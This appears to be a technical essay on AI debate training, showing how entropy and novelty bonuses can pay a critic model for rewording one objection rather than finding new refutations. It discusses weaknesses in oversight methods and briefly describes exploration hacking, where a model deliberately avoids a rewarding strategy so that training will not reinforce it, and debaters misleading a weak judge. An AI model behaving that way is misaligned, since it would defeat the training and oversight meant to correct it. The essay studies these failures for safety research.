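# Cosmetic diversity in AI debate training: when exploration bonuses reward rewording instead of new refutations

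## Debate training and the refutations it has to find

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue over a claim, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which one won. The verdict serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those that earned high rewards. The hope is that a judge too weak to find a mistake alone will still recognise one when a capable opponent points it out.

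Debate training then depends on the opponent finding the mistake. Models under reinforcement learning tend to settle on a few things that work and stop trying others, so designers may add an exploration bonus, which rewards varied or new behaviour on top of the reward for winning. But a model can collect this bonus by rewording one objection many times without mentioning the other mistakes in the claim.

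### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the original rules. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. The debaters improve by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), as the program AlphaZero did at Go.

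Later versions often give the two sides different jobs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic attacks it. One model plays both parts under different prompts. A weaker, fixed model judges by voting eight times on whether the proposer's answer is right. The proposer's reward is the fraction r of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r.

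Suppose a proposer says that a drug cut deaths by 30%, and cites a study in which 40 of every 1,000 treated patients died, against 50 of every 1,000 untreated. A drop from 50 deaths to 40 is a cut of only 20%. The patients also chose their own treatment, so those who took the drug may have been healthier to begin with. A critic could win on either point, but the arithmetic error is the better one to raise because the judge can check it with one division, whereas the objection about patients' choices leads to a long argument over how different the two groups were.

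### Why honesty should win, and what that assumes

The case for debate rests on one claim, which Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Where it does, a proposer who says something false loses to a critic who exposes it, so the best opening move is a claim that no critic can refute. Two debaters who both play as well as possible should therefore end up telling the truth.

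For a debate of two moves, they write the condition for the proposer to win as

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is the proposer's case, y is the critic's reply, and H is the judge, who outputs 1 when siding with the proposer. The formula means that there is a case x such that, for every reply y, the judge sides with the proposer. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of moves grows polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, even though the judge does only a polynomial amount of work. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

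The phrase "for every reply" contains the assumption that the critic succeeds, but a trained critic gives only one reply or a few. If the drug critic raises only the patients' choices and the judge dismisses that objection, the 30% figure stands and the proposer earns a reward for a false number. The judge may even treat the critic's silence as evidence for the figure. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates between people that OpenAI ran in 2019, describes a rule under which an argument counts as correct if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it.

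Later theory removes one unrealistic assumption from the original argument, that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) constructs debates in which the honest side always has a winning strategy that it can carry out in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. This is an improvement because a refutation that no feasible model could compute would be of little use. The theorem shows that such a strategy exists, but it doesn't address whether training will find it.

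Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper, concede that even in theory debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. That condition seems necessary but not sufficient, because a critic may make the strongest argument it has ever produced and still miss a stronger one. Test-time evidence also suggests this. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate improved verdicts on code and logic problems for three of five model pairings. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them.

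In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues wrote that no practical system can reach optimal play, and that they knew of no theory showing that self-play converges to it. They also described a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then become easy to beat by lying again. The game does encourage some exploration, because a losing debater gains from taking risks. It may search for a subtle argument with a small chance of success, although a misleading argument is the same sort of gamble.

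### Why training may never reach the refutation

The usual training algorithms are policy-gradient methods. For each prompt, the model produces a group of complete outputs, called rollouts. The algorithm scores each rollout, subtracts the group's average score, and adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average rollouts more probable and below-average ones less probable. An argument that appears in no rollout does not affect the adjustment.

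Suppose the drug critic would raise the arithmetic error once in 10,000 attempts. With eight rollouts per visit to the claim, the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^8, or about 1 in 1,250. After a hundred visits at that rate, there is still about a 92% chance that the critic has never raised it. Meanwhile, the objection about patients' choices comes up often and sometimes wins, so the algorithm keeps making it more likely. A successful output with a probability far below 1/n rarely turns up in n samples, even though, as *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes, a language model gives every possible output some positive probability.

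The best evidence of how much this matters in practice comes from tasks with checkable answers, which involve no opponent or judge. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on atmospheric science problems where the familiar textbook formula stops applying and the solver needs another. In 19 cases across the two models, the untrained model never produced a correct answer. Reinforcement learning taught the models 3 of them. The researchers then trained one model for 200 more steps on eight problem types it had failed to learn, sampling each problem about ten times as often as before, but it learned none of them. For seven of the eight, none of roughly 8,500 attempts earned a reward, and the gradient stayed at zero.

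The model could still learn those problems. In a randomised comparison, Ran and colleagues showed it between one and four worked examples before the same reinforcement learning, and it learned 16 of 26 cases, compared with 0 of 8 without examples. A critic that defaults to the familiar objection looks much like a solver that defaults to the familiar formula.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied a situation even closer to the critic's. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target, because a program can list every valid solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. Zhou and Li then gave the model only the first number and operation of a solution. Among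 the groups of solutions that the model had nearly stopped using, completion rose from 1.8% to 21%. That rate is low, so failure to start does not explain the whole loss, but the model could still complete some solutions that it rarely began on its own. The drug critic may well have the same problem. Any current model can divide 10 by 50, but nothing in the critic's habits leads it to start the calculation.

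*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), however, reports that reinforcement learning solved programming tasks on which the starting model had failed every sampled attempt. In a warm-up phase, the model earned partial reward for each test its program passed, and only later had to pass them all. Debate has no obvious equivalent to this partial reward. Averaging eight votes gives the critic a graded reward, but the grade reflects how far the judge leans, which is little indication of how close the critic is to an objection it has not made.

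Transfer from easier cases is more likely to work. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model on a graph path-finding task that it never solved at the start. Plain reinforcement learning failed, as did denser rewards, finer credit for individual steps, and a training objective meant to encourage diverse attempts. Adding graphs of intermediate difficulty worked without any change to the algorithm, but adding only very easy graphs did not. Similarly, a critic that learns to check percentages in simple claims might also check them in the drug study. This transfer cannot be relied on for unusual defects, which have few easier versions to learn from.

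### The demand for exploration guarantees

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate to train an AI research assistant. One of the argument's main claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing strategy. To support this claim, they require exploration guarantees, which they define as evidence that the models are not missing high reward from strategies they have not explored. Their example of a missed strategy is a good counterargument that a debater fails to use.

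Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, where a model avoids a rewarding strategy so that training will not reinforce it. They list separately the possibility that training gets stuck in a local optimum, and say they have no good evidence against it. This second possibility is enough to explain the drug critic's failure, since the critic has no motive to hide the arithmetic error and has just never mentioned it. Buhl and colleagues call their ranking of the two dangers mostly a hunch, and local optima may deserve more concern than this ranking gives them.

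According to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees, and this is a major gap. Some of its early ideas would catch the drug critic and others might not. One is to draw many samples from a trusted model and check whether any would have earned more reward, which works if at least one sample contains the division. Another is to hold one debater fixed, train its opponent further, and check whether the fixed debater's reward falls. If the extra training yields only new phrasings of the same objection, that reward may hardly fall, and the test will pass even though training has not found the missing refutation. The sketch also cautions that, whatever the remedy, more exploration helps only if the reward itself is sound.

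### Bonuses for variety, and one objection in five wordings

An exploration bonus is the obvious response to a critic that keeps making the same argument. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over many outputs instead of concentrating it on a few. A novelty bonus rewards an output that differs from earlier or parallel outputs by some measure, such as how few words they share. The motive is sound, since according to *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), the spread of a model's outputs often collapses early in training and the rollouts in each group grow alike, which leaves the algorithm little to compare. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues for rewarding "truly novel and diverse behavior" to get beyond what ordinary training finds.

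For a simplified class of models, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that efficient exploration requires a starting model that already assigns reasonable probability to near-optimal responses. An exploration bonus is thus better suited to finding refutations the starting model rarely produces than those it practically never produces. The bonus also rewards whatever its measure counts as different, which may have little to do with what is wrong with the claim.

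In debate, a refutation is an argument that identifies a real defect in a claim and lets the judge see it. A refutation class is the set of wordings that point to the same defect for the same reason. Cosmetic diversity is variation in wording, format, framing or irrelevant content within the same refutation classes. Substantive diversity is variation across refutation classes or, in problem solving, across solution approaches. An objection that identifies no real defect, such as one based on a made-up quotation from the study, belongs to no refutation class, however original it is.

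Suppose a novelty bonus leads the drug critic to produce these five objections:

| Objection | Defect |
|---|---|
| Patients picked their own treatment, so the groups were never comparable. | Self-selection |
| Without randomisation, healthier people may have opted for the drug. | Self-selection |
| Self-selection bias could explain the whole gap in mortality. | Self-selection |
| Suppose fitter volunteers chose the pill: fewer deaths would follow anyway. | Self-selection |
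| Who decided which arm each person joined? They did, and that confounds everything. | Self-selection |

These five sentences all make the same argument. If the proposer can show that the treated and untreated patients were alike in age and health, all five objections fail and the 30% figure stands. A simple word-level measure would still count them as five almost entirely different arguments. It divides the number of words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in both together, and no pair here scores above 6% because the only word any two share is "the".

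Rewording has some value, since a judge may miss a point in one phrasing and grasp it in another. People also reword their arguments without a bonus. In the early free-text debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues saw debaters repeat slightly different versions of their most compelling point when they should have been narrowing down the disagreement. In training, however, a bonus can reward this habit.

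The same measure can also undervalue the missing argument. Suppose the critic finally writes, "Without the drug 50 died, with the drug 40: a 20% cut." This sentence shares three words with the second objection in the table, an overlap of 18%. A bonus based on this measure would be smaller for this sentence, the critic's only new refutation, than for any of the four rewordings that followed its first objection. The example is contrived, and other phrasings of the arithmetic would score better.

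## Why a bonus can pay for rewording: the theory

Counting shared words is a crude way to compare arguments, and a better measure of distance might help the drug critic. It wouldn't fix every exploration bonus, because an entropy bonus rewards rewording without measuring distance at all.

### One number for two kinds of variety

Let Y be the text of a critique and C its refutation class, with one extra class for critiques that identify no real defect. The entropy of Y is

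H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

measured in units called nats. It is zero if the critic always writes the same text, and ln n if it chooses evenly among n texts. Since the text determines the class, p(y) equals the probability of the class times the probability of the text within that class. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

H(Y) = H(C) + H(Y|C)

The first term on the right measures the variety of refutation classes, and the second measures the average variety of wordings within a class. An entropy bonus rewards their sum.

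Suppose one critic makes a single objection in 1,000 equally likely wordings. Its entropy is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, all from the second term. Another critic chooses evenly among four different refutations and always words each the same way. Its entropy is ln 4, or 1.4 nats, all from the first term. The first critic's bonus is about five times larger. To earn the same bonus without rewording, the second critic would need 1,000 different refutations of the same claim, which is more than most claims have.

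Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, apply the same identity to language models that solve mathematics problems. They separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, then split the entropy of valid solutions into variety of strategy and variety of expression. They trained two models with six reinforcement-learning methods and found that a model's overall entropy did not predict its accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the two models finished with 61% and 71% on a standard test, up from 49% and 36%. Wrong outputs also had higher entropy per token than right ones in all 12 comparisons on matched questions, and the difference was clear in ten. A bonus on total entropy may therefore reward a model for being unsure and wrong. However, Yu and colleagues ran each method only once and did not measure variety of expression, so we can't tell from their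 results how much of the entropy was rewording.

### What an entropy bonus makes optimal

Suppose the critic maximises its expected reward plus λ times its entropy, where λ sets the size of the bonus:

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability of text y, and r(y) is its reward. The probabilities must sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero under that constraint gives r(y) − λ(ln π(y) + 1) + μ = 0, where μ is the same constant for every text. Rearranging,

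π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/λ)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this well-known result through statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning. It implies that texts with equal rewards get equal probabilities. If a class has N wordings and each earns r, the class's share of the probability is proportional to N × exp(r/λ). The share therefore increases with r + λ ln N, so having ten times as many wordings raises it as much as an extra 2.3λ of reward would.

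The drug critic example shows how large this effect can be. Its figures, here and below, are original calculations with invented inputs. Suppose the arithmetic refutation always wins, for a reward of 1, and has 10 wordings. The objection about patients' choices, padded with filler, wins half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, and has a million wordings. Producing a million wordings takes only six places in the text with ten interchangeable phrases each.

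At λ = 0.1, the refutation has a weight of 10 × e^10, or about 220,000. The padded objection has a weight of 1,000,000 × e^5, or about 148 million. The refutation therefore gets about 0.15% of the probability, and the critic's expected reward from the judge is about 0.5 when it could have been 1. The two classes have equal weight when λ = 0.5 / ln 100,000, or about 0.043.

That calculation applies to a critic that has already learned what every text earns. If the critic has never won with the refutation, the bonus pushes it towards giving all 1,000,010 texts equal probability. With equal probabilities, it would state the refutation about once in 100,000 attempts. The untrained critic in the earlier example stated it once in 10,000, so here the exploration bonus makes finding the refutation ten times less likely.

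### How a KL penalty differs

Designers often use a KL penalty as well as, or instead of, an entropy bonus. It lowers the reward as the model's distribution of outputs moves away from that of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. KL divergence is the measure of how far apart the two distributions are. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in the same way as above:

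π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the reference model and β is the size of the penalty. An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference model gives every text the same probability.

A class's share now depends on the total probability that the reference model gives it. Splitting that total among more wordings does not increase it, so a critic gains nothing by adding rewordings. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) likewise reports that, within classes of equal reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's proportions.

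Suppose that the reference model states the refutation once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise makes the padded objection. The refutation's share at the optimum would then be:

| λ or β | With an entropy bonus | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 69% |
| 0.043 | about 50% | about 91% |
| 0.03 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The KL penalty does better here because the reference model happens to give the refutation more probability than a simple count of wordings would. If the reference model produced the refutation only once in a million attempts, the refutation's share at β = 0.1 would be 0.015%, a tenth of its share with the entropy bonus. A KL penalty removes the incentive to reword but preserves the model's initial tendencies.

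It also doesn't guarantee that several refutations survive. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) define a strategy as a group of outputs that training updates tend to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the best strategy if its reward exceeds the second best's by enough relative to β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a more hopeful theorem. If the reference policy gives every option some probability, the optimal policy does too, and the paper concludes that the model cannot collapse to a narrow set of outputs. The theorem is correct, but it does little to protect the drug critic from collapse. A refutation with a 0.15% share has a probability above zero, but only about 1.2% of groups of eight rollouts would contain it.

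### Why entropy bonuses gain little in language-model training

Entropy bonuses have a good record in robotics and games, where they keep an agent from settling too early on a mediocre habit. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, asks why they help language models so little. The answer begins with an upper bound on how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible reward. An entropy bonus shrinks one part of this bound, but it adds a bias term equal to

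λ ln(|A|^T / |A*|)

Here |A| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, T is the maximum length of a response and |A*| is the number of optimal responses. The fraction is the ratio of possible responses to optimal ones. It may be modest in a game with a few moves, but it is enormous for a language model, which chooses from about 100,000 tokens at every step.

The same expression also applies to the drug critic, which has 1,000,010 possible texts and 10 optimal ones. The bias term reaches 0.5, the full difference in reward between the two arguments, at λ ≈ 0.043. This is the break-even point found above.

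Shen tested the idea on an artificial task with 100,000 actions. An entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were. In two mathematics training runs, adding the bonus to the standard algorithm GRPO raised the average score on six benchmarks by only 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points. In one run, entropy began to fluctuate wildly partway through, and the fixed λ did not correct it. In a similar comparison in *DyJR* (2026), average accuracy was 29.7% with the bonus and 29.8% without it. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, saw entropy explode and training become unstable when they added the bonus directly to the objective.

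These results show that entropy bonuses do little good, but they don't show that rewording is the reason. Most of the responses counted in |A|^T are gibberish, and a bonus that spreads probability over gibberish would also perform badly. To reduce this problem, Shen calculates entropy over only the more likely tokens at each step, leaving out the bottom quarter or third. Shen also adjusts λ during training. With both changes, average scores rose by about two and three points over plain GRPO. For a debate critic, though, the trimming would probably leave most rewording in place, because good synonyms are among the likely tokens. Shen also suggests grouping similar actions before calculating entropy, which would bring the bonus closer to H(C) if somebody can decide which arguments are similar.

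### Bonuses in a zero-sum game

Debate adds a complication, since two models train against each other. In the version described earlier, the two rewards are r and 1 − r, which always total 1. Now give each debater its own bonus, B_P for the proposer and B_C for the critic. The total becomes

1 + λ(B_P + B_C)

This total depends on how the debaters behave, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Both can gain by padding their arguments with varied filler, whatever the judge decides. The case for honesty in debate relies on each side's interest in exposing the other, but here they also share an interest in being wordy.

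The natural fix is to subtract the opponent's bonus from each debater's reward, which makes the two rewards sum to a constant again. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) uses this form, with one player maximising and the other minimising the payoff plus τ times the first player's entropy minus τ times the second's.

However, the repair does not change the incentive to reword, as a short original derivation shows. If the proposer's bonus depends only on the proposer's own wording, it is a constant for the critic, and subtracting a constant from every option's payoff does not change which option is best. The equilibrium conditions in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* lead to the same conclusion. In equilibrium, the difference in expected payoff between two actions equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Two wordings that do equally well against the opponent therefore get equal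 probability, so a class with 1,000 such wordings still gets 1,000 times the total probability of a class with one.

In a debate of several turns, the subtraction may also reward the critic for steering towards narrow points on which the proposer has to repeat itself, because the critic's questions affect how varied the proposer's replies can be.

There is still a good reason to put such terms in a game. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) prove in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that without them, a common family of learning rules can cycle indefinitely in zero-sum games. Irving and colleagues worried about a similar cycle, in which debaters alternate between honesty and lying. Giving each player its own bonus and subtracting the opponent's, as in the repair above, makes learning converge, but to a slightly different equilibrium from the original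 game's.

Perolat and colleagues also show how to get back to the original equilibrium. They solve the modified game, use the solution as the reference for a new modified game, and repeat. For the drug critic at λ = 0.1, starting from an even spread over all texts, the refutation's share would be 0.15% after one round, 18% after two and 97% after three. This is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that the proposer stays the same and that training solves each round exactly. With language models, a critic that rarely states the refutation in the first round may never learn how much reward it brings.

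### Multiplying or adding a novelty score

The effect of a novelty bonus depends on how the designer combines it with the reward. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse several combinations. In one, each rollout's reward is multiplied by its average distance from the others. If k of n rollouts succeed with the same answer and the rest are failures that differ from it, the group's total is

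k(n − k)/(n − 1)

With eight rollouts, the total is largest, at about 2.3, when four succeed, and it falls to zero when all eight succeed. A critic that always finds the decisive refutation would therefore score worse than one that finds it half the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues obtain this result with a measure that recognises identical answers perfectly. If the measure instead treats every rewording as completely different, eight rewordings of the refutation score 8, the same as eight different refutations. Multiplying by novelty penalises repetition heavily, and rewording is the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

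Another version multiplies a group's average reward by the fraction of its answers that are distinct. Suppose a critic knows two winning refutations and uses each twice in four rollouts. The score is 1 × 2/4 = 0.5. If it replaces one of the four with a new argument that loses, the score rises to 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.56. As GX-Chen and colleagues note, the policy that maximizes this score does not earn the most reward.

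Adding the novelty score to the reward distorts the ranking of policies less, but they found the outcome extremely sensitive to α, the weight on the added term. Too small a weight may produce no diversity, and too large a weight makes low-reward policies optimal. For the drug critic, an added bonus is much safer than an entropy bonus. Suppose the bonus is α times the fraction of the other rollouts that are worded differently. A critic that chooses evenly among the refutation's ten wordings earns an average bonus of 0.9α. Using the padded objection's million wordings instead raises that to only about α, so the padded objection comes out ahead only if α exceeds 5. The bonus stops growing once all the rollouts differ, which protects the quality of the arguments. This limit also means that a critic with one refutation and ten wordings can gain at most another 0.1α by finding a second refutation.

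### The noisy television

Researchers who trained agents to explore games and mazes met an older form of this problem. A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly, on the assumption that these are unfamiliar. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, and the agents performed surprisingly well. With one version of the bonus, they scored higher than randomly acting agents in 75% of the Atari games, although the score was not part of their reward.

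Burda and colleagues also identified a failure in which an agent can keep collecting the bonus by watching a screen of random images, because it can never learn to predict the next one. They tested this in a maze containing a television that the agent controlled, and they observe that an agent which is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes it as a failure to distinguish noise that no amount of data can remove from uncertainty that learning can reduce. It also separates the case of a television that is already on from that of one the agent turns on with a remote control.

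*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), explains that each new state in text generation is just the previous text plus the token the model chose, so all the randomness comes from the model. A language model is therefore always in the position of the agent that holds the television's remote control. For a critic, the television is a random choice among synonyms. A maze agent in front of a screen has stopped looking for the exit, but a critic that rewords an objection can still win the debate. It can collect the exploration bonus and the reward for winning at once, which makes the failure harder to notice.

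One early solution was to reward improvement in prediction, so that noise earns nothing once the predictor has learned all it can. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests a recent version in a grid world where half the cells show random patterns. In debate, a bonus of this kind should give little reward for shuffling synonyms, since no predictor gets better at guessing a random choice. A new refutation would earn the bonus until it became familiar, but so would a new style, such as phrasing every objection as a question. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes a similar weakness in one curiosity method, which would not be distracted by a television showing a few preset images at random but could be trapped by an endless series of new ones.

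### Small, fading and winners-only bonuses

A designer might reply that a sensible bonus is too small to do this damage. The formulas partly support that reply. At λ = 0.03, the decisive refutation keeps more than 99% of the probability. In general, the break-even point is

λ = (difference in reward) / ln(ratio of the numbers of wordings)

Nobody knows these quantities before training. If the two arguments differ by one vote out of eight, a difference in reward of 0.125, the break-even point falls from 0.043 to 0.011. If instead the padded objection has ten more places for interchangeable phrases, it falls to about 0.014. A value small enough to be safe for every claim may barely encourage exploration.

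Another option is to start with a large bonus and let it fade. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) gives this some support by showing that a game with entropy terms can approximate the original, and that changing the weight of those terms changes the game's values by a bounded amount. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation, shows that as the weight of a KL penalty approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single output with the highest reward. The same holds for an entropy bonus, so a fading bonus would eventually remove the padded objection if training had found the refutation by then.

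Shrinking the bonus would still not leave the critic with a range of refutations. Any refutation that wins slightly less often than the best one disappears in the limit. If two refutations win equally often, λ cancels out of the comparison, so their shares depend on how many wordings each has, however small the bonus becomes. In practice, the range may be even narrower. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small KL weight pushes a model towards ever fewer valid outputs when the model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly.

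Giving the bonus only to winning arguments is a better safeguard. If a win earns 1 + b, where b is the bonus for new wording, the padded objection earns half that on average. The refutation earns more for any b if the critic rewords it too. If the critic repeats the refutation word for word, it gets no bonus, but the padded objection still overtakes it only when b is greater than 1. This safeguard depends on the judge's accuracy, since a false objection that fools the judge also counts as a win.

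A winners-only bonus still does little to help the critic find another refutation. Suppose one winning refutation has 1,000 wordings, and the critic discovers a second that has 10. If the critic spreads its probability evenly over all 1,010 texts, its entropy rises from ln 1,000 to ln 1,010, a gain of 0.01 nats. Finding ten more wordings of the first refutation would raise it by the same amount. At λ = 0.1, discovering the second refutation adds 0.001 to the critic's reward, whereas a bonus on H(C) alone could add as much as 0.07.

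## Can diversity measures tell a new idea from a new wording?

A designer who wants to base the exploration bonus on H(C) alone has to tell which critiques make the same point. Designers usually rely instead on automatic measures of how much a set of texts varies.

### Counting words and equations

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number, so a score of 1 means no run of n words occurs twice. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) adds a corrected version that divides by the number of different n-grams expected from the same number of random draws.

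Self-BLEU adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU measures what share of a text's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs also occur in reference texts, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the references. Self-BLEU scores each text in a set against all the others and averages the results. A high value means the texts are alike, so researchers usually report 1 − Self-BLEU.

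Here are both measures for two sets of critiques of the drug claim. The scores are original calculations that ignore punctuation.

| Critiques | Refutation classes | Distinct-2 | 1 − Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five earlier wordings of the self-selection objection | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "The 30% figure is wrong because the patients chose their own treatment." / "The 30% figure is wrong because a drop from 50 to 40 is 20%." | 2 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

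The five wordings contain 49 pairs of neighbouring words, all different, so they get the highest possible score on both measures. The second set contains an extra refutation but scores lower because its two sentences begin the same way.

For mathematics, some researchers instead extract every equation from a set of solutions and divide the number of distinct equations by the total. This measure doesn't count the prose, but a critic can make the same arithmetic point with different equations, such as 50 − 40 = 10, 10/50 = 0.2, 40/50 = 0.8 or 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Four critiques that each used a different one of these would get a perfect score while making the same refutation. The measure also can't assess critiques about the patients' choices, because they contain no equations.

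*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) offers a fair test of diversity measures. Crowd workers wrote sets of responses with either similar or different content, and were encouraged to vary their words in both cases. A good measure should still tell the two kinds of set apart. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) adds that shuffling a sentence's words or inserting nonsense should not raise the score. Distinct-2 fails that requirement because shuffling creates new word pairs.

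### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and tends to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The cosine distance between texts a and b is

d(a, b) = 1 − E(a)·E(b) / (‖E(a)‖ ‖E(b)‖)

where E(a) is the vector for a. The distance is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. Many synonyms barely change the vector, so this measure should be harder to fool than a word count.

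However, two texts can be alike in topic, tone or level of detail as well as in argument, and a single similarity score combines all of these. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which introduced a widely used embedding model, notes that two arguments count as similar only if they make the same claim for the same reason. The model's correlation with human ratings of argument similarity fell by about seven points on topics outside its training data. Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, report that embedding methods often confuse similar reasoning with other similarities in language. They found the same fault when they asked GPT-4o-mini to score logical overlap directly. It rated one argument as closer to an argument from another domain, with which it shared the abstract idea of necessity, than to a clearly more similar one on its own topic.

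Heldring and Torres propose comparing arguments by their premises and conclusions. Their similarity score is

σ × (overlap of premises) + (1 − σ) × (overlap of what the conclusions imply)

where σ is a weight between 0 and 1. They prove that the score reaches 1 only when two arguments have logically equivalent premises and conclusions. This is close to the idea of a refutation class. If the arithmetic and self-selection objections both conclude that the study does not support the 30% figure, they share a conclusion but no premises, and score 1 − σ. The difficulty moves to an earlier step, in which a language model extracts the premises. If it extracts "patients picked their own treatment" from one critique and "healthier people may have opted for the drug" from another, two wordings of one objection also end up with no premises in common.

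Semantic entropy is meant to measure variety of meaning but not of phrasing, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains. The method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples several answers, then uses a smaller model to check whether each answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true the second must be too. It groups answers that entail each other into one cluster, adds up the probabilities within each cluster, and computes the entropy over the clusters. If the clusters matched the refutation classes, this entropy would equal H(C).

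Entailment clusters work well for short answers to factual questions. In a check on 300 answers, the entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared entailment clusters with a human rater's groupings and found looser agreement, with scores from 0.61 to 0.89 on three scales where 1 is a perfect match. Clustering by embeddings did about as well.

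This method fits arguments less well. "Patients picked their own treatment" and "healthier people may have opted for the drug" make the same objection, but neither entails the other. A strict entailment test could therefore put all five wordings in separate clusters. If they were equally likely, the semantic entropy would be ln 5, or 1.6 nats, the same as for five different refutations. *Measuring the Similarity of Sentential Arguments in Dialog* (2017) reports the same problem in arguments about topics such as gun control, where people repeated a point but left more or less of it implicit. The paper favors testing whether two arguments concern the same facet of an issue. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes another option, replacing all-or-nothing clusters with graded links so that related answers no longer count as completely different.

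### What people count as a different approach

The most direct evidence about these measures comes from mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three ways: the mathematical tools they use (such as algebra versus geometry), how they set up the problem (such as defining an auxiliary function versus substituting directly), or the viewpoint they take (such as coordinates versus a classical geometric figure).

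Even in mathematics, people often disagree about whether two solutions take the same approach. The researchers chose 20 problems and four pairs of correct, model-written solutions to each. Seventeen annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field labeled the 80 pairs "same approach" or "different approach", with two independent labels per pair. The two labels agreed on 80% of pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. By the researchers' own sorting, half the pairs shared an approach, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

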